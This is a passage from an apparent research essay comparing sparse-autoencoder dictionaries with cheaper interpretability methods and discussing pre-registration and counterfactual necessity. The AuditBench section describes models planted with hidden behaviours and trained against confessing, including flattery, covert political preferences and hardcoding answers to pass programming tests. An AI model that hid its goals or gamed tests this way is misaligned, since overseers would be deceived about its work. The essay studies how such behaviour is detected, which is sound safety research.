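Overall, the pipelines scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and how interesting three language models rated their hypotheses. They differed most clearly in level of abstraction, scored from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (general behaviour). The language-model pipeline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, and the dictionary between 2.4 and 3.5. For the harmful advice, the language-model pipeline reported advice that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one of the dictionary's hypotheses mentioned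 more connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harmful actions. An auditor in a hurry might well skip the second hypothesis, even though both led to the right model more than 90% of the time.

The dictionary's hypotheses were more accurate on the two Gemini releases, the only pair without a planted behaviour, at 72.3% against 63.4%. That is a fair lead, since guessing gives 50%. The team then confirmed by counting that tables and equations had both become more common in the newer release. Tables rose from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%, and equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. This is only one pair of models, but defenders of dictionaries could reasonably say that it resembles real use more than the other two pairs do.

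The failure on Gemma came from the prompts. The model did show the planted assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but Kempf and colleagues judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 replies to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the replies assumed the user was a woman, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. They think a method with access to the model's activations could plausibly have found the assumption.

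The most important limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their measures apply only to hypotheses a pipeline produced, so true differences that both pipelines missed go uncounted. If each pipeline listed 20 true differences, the scores would be the same whether 25 existed or 500. This matters for a discovery tool because the raising rate depends on how many findings a method fails to raise. The planted behaviours provide only two data points on this, and each pipeline found one of them. "About even" therefore describes the quality of what the pipelines reported, and is much weaker evidence that they miss true differences at similar rates.

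The judge is another weak point, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also proposed or labelled the hypotheses in both pipelines. Its judgments were also inconsistent: it once classified a reply containing the words "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another reply with the same words as not assuming one.

Nanda is an author of both papers, and both used the same dictionary, so neither loyalty to a method nor a difference in dictionaries explains why the earlier comparison favoured dictionaries and the later one didn't. Kempf and colleagues changed the baseline, the number of hypotheses and the scoring. The dictionary probably did better in the earlier comparison partly because of the baseline it was compared with.

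### Concepts that people had labelled in images

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, the image study discussed earlier, also compared dictionaries with older methods that learn without labels, all on the same image model's activations. Both scores below use each method's best unit for each labelled category. Average precision is 1 when a unit ranks every correct image patch above every wrong one, and coverage is the share of categories where the best unit's average precision is at least 0.3.

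| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best sparse autoencoder variant | 0.389 | 57.6% |

Among the unsupervised methods, the dictionaries clearly did best in this comparison. They had more candidates than some of the others, with 16,384 latents against 256 components in principal component analysis. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst of all, so the number of candidates can't fully explain the dictionaries' lead.

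The study's butterfly test comes closer to a real search because the category labels don't choose the latent. The researchers ranked latents by how well their activations separated two lookalike subspecies:

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

A latent with an AUC of 0.95 scores 0.90. Computing the score requires only the subspecies label for each photograph, which any biologist would have. For each of three pairs, an expert examined the five highest-ranked latents and found that three to five of them matched known traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Anyone could examine five latents, so this result is better evidence than the coverage figures about whether the method can raise a finding. However, the expert already knew the traits, and the test included no other method. The natural comparison would have been a probe trained to separate the subspecies, with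 a map of the wing regions it relies on.

### The traces that fine-tuning leaves

Methods that use activations can also work without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as loving cats or believing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

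They read the averages in two ways. One converts an average into the words it most resembles, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other adds the average to the model's activations while the model answers an ordinary question. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model gave an answer that included a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%. The method needs the weights of both models, but it doesn't need labels, a trained dictionary or a concept named by the user.

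This is an unaided success for a cheap method, and an impressive one, but narrow fine-tuning makes it unusually easy. If every training text is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cake all the time, even when it is processing something else. The difference in activations on text i is then a constant shift c plus something specific to that text:

dᵢ = c + eᵢ

Averaging over N texts leaves c unchanged and shrinks the specific part by a factor of about √N, which is 100 for 10,000 texts. If c is a tenth the size of a typical eᵢ, it is ten times larger than the noise that remains after averaging. A behaviour that shifts the activations by the same amount, but in only one text out of a thousand, contributes a thousand times less to the average. This is about a hundredth of the noise, so the method will miss it.

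Minder and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation. When they replaced the activations along the average direction with those of the original model, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training texts. Two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift were a kind of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above the level for identifying the broad topic, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

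A test on planted behaviours can therefore overstate the value of methods that need little compute. A shift present on every text is the easiest for an average to detect, so a dictionary can do little better. Defenders of dictionaries claim that they are better at separating many smaller, overlapping changes, such as those made when a company retrains a model for general use. The traces may also help a dictionary's user, since a latent for cats that is active on unrelated text would be hard to overlook. But if every method that uses activations does well for the same reason, the test won't show which would do better at finding something nobody planted.

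### AI investigators with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a raising rate as defined earlier. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They trained in each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 56 models in total.

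An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. Because the agent didn't know the behaviour beforehand, the share of successful runs with a set of tools directly estimates how often the agent raises the right hypothesis with those tools within that budget.

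| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of its reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

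According to Sheshadri and colleagues, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The best prompting tools did better than every tool that used activations, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

Dictionaries did help with one model, which had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, where latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. If the dictionary made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about once in 130 times, and there were 56 models in which it could have occurred. The role of those latents is plausible enough that I doubt the result was only luck. But the model was one of the 12 on which the team had developed its tools, and the agent succeeded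 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with each of three other tools.

The failures help explain why the dictionary did badly. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The dictionary produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was close to the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy but generating the right one is hard, which is the hindsight asymmetry within a single search. Agents had the same problem with prompting tools. Petri's summaries explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

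Some features of the test probably put the dictionary at a disadvantage. The agent received the latents that were most active on 50 general prompts, without a comparison to the original model, although that kind of comparison had made the average differences so informative. The dictionary was again Goodfire's, trained on the original Llama, so it had no latents learned from the planted behaviours. Jiang and colleagues also note that Goodfire had removed many latents for harmful concepts before releasing it, which probably matters little for flattery but could matter for other behaviours. The best prompting tools also relied on helper models, whose work didn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens.

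The way the behaviours were planted also helped the prompting tools. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, because such models tend to reproduce those documents. The gains were modest on models trained with example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. On these hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

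### Where each kind of method led

Dictionaries did best when a statistic could rank all the latents before anyone read a label. In the tests on headlines, speeches, planted word pairings and images, this ranking reduced thousands of candidates to a short list, while methods that needed fewer resources either couldn't examine as many candidates or examined the wrong kind of unit. Language models with good prompts did best when the searcher had to find out what was odd about a model by talking to it, and they did as well as dictionaries at describing differences between two models' replies. Average activation differences revealed narrow fine-tuning far better than chat did, but they were not tested against a dictionary.

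The evidence from language models is also limited. Jiang et al., Kempf et al. and Sheshadri et al. all used the same Goodfire dictionary, so a flaw in it would affect all three comparisons. Movva et al. found the clearest advantage for dictionaries, but they were testing their own method, and the language models they used are now well out of date.

The field still lacks a head-to-head test of a dictionary, average activation differences and a well-built prompting pipeline on findings that nobody planted. Such a test could start with two successive releases of an open model. All three methods would need the same access to both models, and the dictionary's user would need a ranked list of what had changed. The organisers would also have to pool and verify everything the methods found, so that each method could be marked down for what it missed.

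## What can pre-registration fix, and what can it not?

A team that compares a dictionary with other methods has to choose layers, texts and a way of ranking hypotheses. If it makes these choices after seeing the results, it can report the version in which its favourite method did best. Three layers, two sets of texts and two ranking rules already give it 12 versions to choose from.

Researchers who pre-register a study write down their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data, and file the plan somewhere that records the date. Clinical trials adopted the practice first, and psychology followed after a 2015 project repeated a set of published studies (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). In that project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Registered studies tend to report smaller effects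 and more null results. This could be because registration curbs selective reporting, or because careful researchers are more likely to register.

### Registering a search instead of a finding

Pre-registration seems useless for discovery, the kind of work that dictionaries are supposed to be good at, because nobody can register a discovery before making it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) reports a small study in which a PhD student worried that registration could not have covered an earlier project, which had led to insights about transformers, the networks behind language models. The student stopped worrying after realising that the project had been exploratory and so was not something to register.

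Researchers can pre-register a search without predicting what it will find. Someone using a dictionary can't name in advance the latent that will matter, but can say how they will choose which latents to read. Hofman and colleagues make a similar point about selecting variables, where it is sometimes better to specify the process than its outcome. A registered search fixes the data, the methods, the budget, the number of hypotheses someone will read, the rule for ranking them, the rule for stopping and the rubric for grading. The plan doesn't restrict what the team can find, but it commits them to counting the result, even if they find nothing.

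### A model registration

The plan below is for a search for unknown flaws in labelled datasets, like the one in DeepMind's harmful and harmless requests. These terms apply to both arms of the study:

- **Data:** twelve new datasets, each with two classes of text, that nobody in the study has opened. The organisers keep back 500 texts from each class for grading.
- **Searches:** six per dataset in each arm, or 72 per arm, with searchers assigned at random.
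- **Budget and stopping rule:** six hours and $50 of computing per search. The search ends when either runs out or the searcher reaches the reading limit.
- **Output:** up to ten hypotheses of the form "X is more common in class A".
- **Grading:** someone who sees only the wording marks the 1,000 fresh texts for X. The hypothesis counts if X is at least 10 percentage points more common in the class it names. Restating the definition of the classes doesn't count.
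- **Verdict:** the main result is the difference between the arms in confirmed hypotheses per search. One arm wins if the 95% interval for its lead lies wholly above 0.5. If the interval lies wholly between −0.5 and 0.5, the arms are about equal, and otherwise the result is undecided.

The arms differ in these respects:

| | Dictionary arm | Cheap-method arm |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A named public dictionary at a named layer, with its published labels | Logistic regression on the same layer, and a named language model with one fixed prompt asking how the classes differ |
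| Ranking rule | Latents by how far their AUC is from 0.5 | Texts by the regression's score, from both ends, and the model's suggestions in the order given |
| Reading limit | 50 latents, with ten texts for each | 250 texts from each end, and 20 suggestions |

The 10-point threshold rejects most worthless hypotheses. If X is equally common in both classes, the difference between two samples of 500 has a standard deviation of at most about 3.2 points. A worthless hypothesis then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, and a list of ten such hypotheses has less than a 1% chance of containing one that passes. If the graders could lower the threshold to 3 points after seeing the lists, up to one worthless hypothesis in six would pass.

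When AI agents do the searching, the plan needs more detail. In Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version and prompts, the sampling settings and the retry limits, with the same details for any model used for grading. They also state how many prompts they tried beforehand. Rerunning an agent takes seconds and costs pennies, so a team can try many set-ups and leave no trace.

Vaccaro shows how much this can matter by simulating anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. A comparison of search methods using agents has at least as many settings to vary.

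### Recording forecasts before results

Registration can also record what people expect. Anthropic's team had expected Claude not to plan its rhymes, but it published that expectation together with the result, so readers have to trust the team's memory. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that researchers judge a result partly by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way to record what they believed before the study.

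They propose collecting forecasts routinely, which they expect to help people interpret results, reduce the bias against null results, and improve both forecasting and the design of experiments. They argue that the bias would shrink because researchers could compare a finding with the average expert prediction instead of with zero. If experts had given a quick method an 80% chance of finding a flaw and it found none, that failure would be worth publishing.

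The three economists' proposal led to the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post surveys that take 5 to 15 minutes to collect forecasts. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, researchers can wait for their results before looking at the forecasts, or look first and add measurements where the forecasters are unsure.

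Experts have an unimpressive record of forecasting experimental results. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) found that experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate, and that their field made no difference. Experts as a group did better than non-experts, though not at ranking the treatments, and a subset of the non-experts forecast better than the experts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies in which behavioural scientists forecast the results of experiments. Nobody has shown that interpretability researchers are equally poor forecasters, but for now one expert's remark that a finding was obvious deserves less weight than the average of many forecasts recorded in advance.

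For a dictionary finding, the organisers could recruit 30 researchers who know the dataset but not the result. They would first ask the researchers to list likely flaws, without any prompts. They would then show them the real finding mixed in with equally plausible false ones, and ask how probable each is. If p is the average probability given to the real finding, −log₂ p measures how surprising it is. This comes to 4.3 bits for a finding rated at 5% and 0.7 bits for one rated at 60%.

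The open list has to come first because it is better evidence of whether anyone would have raised the finding, while the probabilities measure only how believable the finding was once stated.

### Ten predictions about a dictionary paper

Interpretability has one well-known case of dated forecasts. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out on 21 May, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). The probabilities below come from a later Manifold prediction market that quoted the list, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

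| The paper would include | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether a latent's top inputs seem coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Edits with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the dictionary that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Evidence that running a model through its dictionary removes unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
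| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the dictionary's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting anomalies by their poor reconstruction | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training on the latents | 10% | No |
| Edits that nobody had chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No |

He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. On this basis he wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations, and he began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

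The score only weakly supports that. If the ten events were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1.02, so −0.74 is an ordinary result. Casper's own probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven events would happen. The actual outcome was the single most likely one, because every prediction was on the right side of 50%. The forecasts were very good, with a Brier score of only 0.022. They show that Casper understood the field well and correctly expected little evidence of practical usefulness.

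Several commenters objected to Casper's criticism but did not dispute the arithmetic. Chris Leong thought it was too strong, because it mattered whether the method worked on large models at all, and outsiders could not run that experiment. He softened this view after reading Casper's summary. Zack Davis asked whether the paper's steering examples weren't a practical task. Casper replied that he had counted the third prediction as fulfilled because of them, but that nobody had specified the edits in advance or compared them with other methods. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda thought it was unfair to hold Anthropic responsible for a policy memo claiming that researchers had solved the black-box problem. Casper called their points basically fair, but still thought that broad claims about interpretable features contributed to the misconception.

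Davis's question exposes a weakness. Casper both wrote and judged the predictions, and a phrase like "useful type of task" leaves a lot of room for judgment. "The next paper" is also a poor deadline, because a team decides how much to put into one paper. The market used a date instead. It was on whether at least eight of the ten would happen within about a year on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, and it resolved to no.

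Most of the predictions are about whether dictionaries are competitive at tasks people already had in mind. The prediction closest to unaided discovery is that a dictionary will find a new flaw, which he gave a 5% chance. To study the hindsight asymmetry, a forecaster would need to ask a different question, such as whether a dictionary will reveal a flaw that none of 30 researchers had listed.

### Pre-registration in machine learning

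Machine learning researchers have tried a stricter form of registration, first in a small computer vision trial in 2019 and then in workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes papers submitted without results, which propose experiments to run after acceptance. Reviewers have to judge the reasoning and the design, since there are no results to compare. This format, known elsewhere as a registered report, needs qualified reviewers at the planning stage, whereas ordinary registration needs only a third party to date a document. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that publishers should mandate the stricter format and notes that AI venues do not.

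Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter version of pre-registration with two forms. Researchers fill in the first before training any model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They fill in the second after choosing a model but before testing it, reporting any changes to the plan. Six PhD students tried the forms while building a model to predict depression in teenagers. Five saw benefits. But when asked what they would do if the test score came out low, three described going back to the test data and adjusting the model, which the forms are meant to prevent.

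Registered interpretability studies now exist, and several report failures. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested the prediction that planes defined by two active latents would have more holonomy (roughly, how much a small region of activation space twists) than planes defined by one active and one inactive latent. In 2,340 measurements on Gemma 2 2B, the planes with two active latents had about a quarter less. The plan allowed four verdicts, including "undefined" for a comparison that the data could not support, and one of the other hypotheses got that verdict.

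*HiPACE* (2026) registered a test of a proxy for feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. The proxy failed, then failed again in a registered replication on a second model. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probing study, labels each analysis as pre-registered, interpreted by a rule written before the run, exploratory, or a pilot. One registered test showed a gain of 6.4 points, which could easily have passed for a success if no threshold had been set in advance. The registered threshold was 8.25, so the paper reports the result as unclear.

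*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further and words its claims for each possible outcome before collecting data. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also lists unwelcome outcomes in advance, and admits that two of its reported verdicts are ones its authors "would have preferred not to fire".

All of these studies test existing hypotheses. No published study seems to have pre-registered an open search that compares a dictionary with methods that take little compute, so nobody has yet applied pre-registration to the question the two camps disagree on.

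### The limits, and what can be done about them

Pre-registration doesn't keep researchers from knowing the answer in advance. A critic who has read about the full stops in ChatGPT's texts could register a search that compares only the last five characters of each text, follow the plan exactly, and succeed. Preventing this requires separate roles and random assignment. But registration does record the choice of five characters, so readers can judge how much of the finding that choice gave away.

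Someone can also look at the data privately and register afterwards, because a registration date doesn't show whether they had already seen the results. The safest way to prevent this is to use data that doesn't exist yet, such as the next release of a model. Hofman and colleagues instead gave the students the training data early with the outcomes shuffled, so they could see what the data looked like but not what predicted depression. A searcher could read DeepMind's requests with the harmful and harmless labels shuffled, and would see that some were questions without learning that all the questions were harmless.

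Researchers who run pilots can disclose them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which studies how researchers grade automatic labels, reports running a pilot on 40 neurons, then registering its plan, then extending the work to 400.

It also matters who holds the plan. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026), an engineering paper, avoids the word "pre-registration" because its protocol was frozen internally and not deposited in a public registry. Richards kept his plan in his own repository, with a public version history. That is better than nothing, but an outside registry would be more convincing because the owner of a repository can alter its dates.

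Software can enforce a pre-registered plan, but only if someone turns it on. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment will not start unless the protocol matches the committed copy exactly. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a similar safeguard but reports finding no evidence that it had ever run.

A more serious objection is that registration penalises the open-ended reading that leads to discoveries. One of the PhD students feared that it would limit creativity. A good reader of latents follows hunches, changes layer and looks up odd examples, and no ranking rule captures that. But *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out that a registered plan doesn't forbid further exploration. The plan can set aside hours in which searchers do whatever they like, as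 long as both arms get the same hours and the graders use fresh texts. This only partly answers the objection, because a study with a six-hour limit measures only what a method raises in that time and misses what a researcher would have noticed in the third week.

Finally, pre-registration can't be applied to cases already published. Nobody can now register the search that found the wrong labels in CoLA, or learn what people would have forecast before it. The methods can still be tested on new material. For example, about a hundred of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets have no published flaw of this kind. A team could register two methods, ranking tokens with a probe and reading the top latents, and run both on all of those datasets. Some of these studies will go unpublished when the results are dull, and ordinary registration does not prevent that. A registered report would prevent it,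 because the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows which method found more.

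## How can one estimate whether the dictionary was necessary?

The dictionary's counterfactual necessity is the share of its findings that people would have missed without it. This share is undefined until someone specifies which other methods people may use, how much they may spend, and how long they may take. A registered comparison can show which method produces more findings in six hours, but it doesn't measure this share.

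A tool can also speed up a finding without being necessary for it. In a forum post about their paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that simple baselines eventually gave similar results on flawed datasets, but that dictionaries had made the work considerably easier. They thought a future benchmark with a lot of such work and little time might favour dictionaries. If so, auditors could need a dictionary to finish in an afternoon even if they could do without one given a month.

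At least four methods can estimate whether the dictionary was necessary, and each relies on different assumptions. No published study seems to have applied them to dictionary findings, so most of the numbers below are invented to show how the calculations work.

### The probability of necessity

Courts face a similar question when a worker falls ill after exposure to a chemical and might have fallen ill anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. For a dictionary this becomes

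PN = P(the team would have missed the finding without a dictionary | it had one and made the finding)

Nobody can observe this directly, because a team can't make the same search for the first time twice, once with a dictionary and once without. But a randomised trial puts limits on it. If p₁ is the success rate of teams with a dictionary and p₀ the success rate of teams without one, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

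and the lower limit is 0 if p₀ is larger than p₁.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 of 20 teams with a dictionary find a certain mechanism in a model, and 8 of 20 teams without one do. Of 100 such teams, 90 would succeed with a dictionary and 40 without. At least 50 of the 90 would therefore fail without the dictionary, since no more than 40 could succeed without it. At most 60 of the 90 would fail without it, since only 60 of the 100 would. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore between 50/90 and 60/90 (0.56 to 0.67).

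That range exists because some teams might succeed only without a dictionary, for instance if reading latents would use up their time. If no such teams exist, PN is exactly 0.56. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and it is doubtful for search tools. In AuditBench, agents with a tool for steering models towards honesty succeeded less often than agents that could only chat.

These limits treat 18 out of 20 and 8 out of 20 as exact rates, but both are estimates. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data such estimates need, using the delta method, a standard way to approximate the error in a quantity calculated from other estimates. A calculation of this kind gives 95% intervals of about 0.22 to 0.75 for the lower limit and 0.45 to 0.98 for the upper one. Forty teams are enough to show that the dictionary helped, but PN could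 still be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. With 400 teams and the same success rates, the range would shrink to roughly 0.47 to 0.75.

The choice of alternative can matter even more than the sample size. In AuditBench, for the model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a dictionary and 1 of 16 by chatting alone. Ignoring sampling error, PN is therefore at least 0.88 compared with chatting. But the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, and compared with any of those, PN is at most 0.25 and may be zero. The 0.88 is also probably too high, because this model stood out among 56.

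The limits are least informative for findings that are hard to make with any method. In the earlier illustration, searchers raised a finding 30% of the time with a dictionary, and searchers with good judgement raised it 24% of the time without one. PN could then be anything from 0.20 to 1, because the success rates don't show whether those who succeed with a dictionary are almost the same searchers as those who succeed without one or entirely different ones.

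Random assignment matters because teams that choose to use a dictionary may be better at finding mechanisms anyway. Suppose 45 of the 50 teams that choose one succeed, as do 20 of the 50 other teams, so the success rates are again 90% and 40%. Suppose also that a separate trial shows that 55 of the 100 teams would succeed if none of them had a dictionary. Twenty of those are the non-users who succeeded, so the other 35 must be users. Therefore only 10 to 15 of the users' 45 successes depended on the dictionary, and PN falls to between 0.22 and 0.33. This correction is important in interpretability because the people with the best dictionaries often work at well-funded laboratories and know their models well.

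PN measures how much credit a dictionary deserves for a finding that has already been made. A laboratory deciding whether to give its auditors a dictionary instead needs what Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that a team that missed the finding without a dictionary would have made it with one. In the first example it is at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or 0.83. A dictionary can therefore be worth having even if a large share of the findings made with it would have been made without it.

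### The expected delay

Most findings would probably turn up eventually, so it can be more useful to ask how long people would have waited. Let λ be the monthly rate at which someone raises the finding without a dictionary, provided nobody has raised it yet. If λ is constant, then

P(still missing after t months) = e^(−λt)

average wait = 1/λ

If researchers without the dictionary would make the finding at a rate of 5% a month, a number invented for illustration, the probability that it is still missing after two years is e^(−1.2), or 0.30, and the average wait is 20 months. If the finding concerns a fault in a model that its developer will replace after six months, the probability that it is still missing by then is e^(−0.3), or 0.74. The dictionary was therefore probably needed to make the finding before the model is replaced, but probably not to make it within two years.

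To estimate the rate, organisers can divide the number of unaided successes by the total time people spent searching, including the time of those who gave up. Three successes in 60 team-months give a rate of 5% a month. With so few successes, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 15% a month, so the probability that the finding is still missing after two years could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.78.

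The 5% rate in this calculation also applies to only one team. If four teams search independently, the rate for the field is 20% a month, and the chance that all four miss the finding for two years is below 1%. If nobody is looking, the rate may be close to zero, even if the search would be easy.

Other sciences offer some evidence on how often separate researchers make the same discovery at about the same time, and Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count these cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said this had already happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of nearly every protein structure that biologists submitted to a central database found duplicates for 2.9% of proteins. An upper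 estimate of simultaneous invention for US patents is 0.02%.

Clancy then assumes that a project takes a year and that a dropped idea has the same 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else. The probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. If the annual chance is 10%, the probability is 12%. He considers the 10% rate plausible for important ideas because more people pursue them. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

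On Clancy's account, the discoveries most at risk of not being made are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people try to make them. Defenders of dictionaries claim that dictionaries are good at this kind of discovery. For example, nobody was trying to find out whether all the harmless requests in DeepMind's data had question marks. The general figures therefore somewhat support the view that an unexpected finding could remain undiscovered for a long time, though they come from fields where one attempt can take years, while searching a dataset takes hours.

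The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. Better AI agents could raise it quickly. If it doubled to 10% a month in the second year, the probability that the finding was still missing after two years would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Differences between findings have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all findings have a rate of 9% and half a rate of 1%. The average is still 5%, but 45% of the findings are missing after two years, and the average wait is 56 months instead of 20. Calculating delays from an average rate will therefore underestimate how long the hard findings take.

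### The overlap between methods

A comparison of two methods usually leaves out what both of them missed, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledged about their own test. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They use a method called capture-recapture, which also works for findings. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a dictionary raises 40 true findings about a model and a set of cheap methods raises 30, with 12 on both lists. The dictionary raised 12 of the 30 findings on the other list, or 40%. If it raises 40% of all findings, and it raised 40, there must be about 100:

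N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 of an estimated 100 findings, so about 42 are still missing. The simpler methods found 12 of the dictionary's 40 findings, an estimated detection rate of 30%, and missed the other 28. Probably not all 28 needed a dictionary, because other people running the simpler methods again would probably find some of them.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a finding more likely to be on the other. But the dictionary and the simpler methods probably both find the conspicuous things first. Suppose there are 200 findings, of which 20 are easy and 180 are hard. The dictionary finds 80% of the easy ones and 13.3% of the hard ones, while the simpler methods find 60% and 10%. On average the lists would again contain 40 and 30 findings with 12 in common, and the formula would again give 100, half the true number.

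If the methods specialise in different kinds of finding, the error goes the other way. Kempf and colleagues' dictionary tended to describe specific words and symbols, while their language-model pipeline described general behaviour. Suppose there are 80 findings, half of each kind. The dictionary raises 80% of the specific ones and 20% of the general ones, while the pipeline raises 20% and 55%. The expected overlap is then about 11, so the formula estimates a total of about 111 findings instead of 80.

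Even if the assumption holds, an overlap of 12 is small, so the estimate of 100 has a wide 95% interval, roughly 65 to 130. Someone must also verify the findings before counting them, because if 10 of the dictionary's 40 were false, the estimate would drop to 75. Matching the two lists more loosely or more strictly would also change the overlap. With a third, rather different method, the organisers could check whether all three pairs of lists give similar totals. If they don't, at least one pair isn't independent.

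### Independent discovery at about the same time

If a group without a dictionary makes the same discovery in the same month, its work is direct evidence of what can be found without one. Historians and sociologists call such cases multiples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that they suggest discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

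Merton also pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Without that number, he wrote, we can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, goes further and denies that multiples are evidence that society and culture determine discoveries at all.

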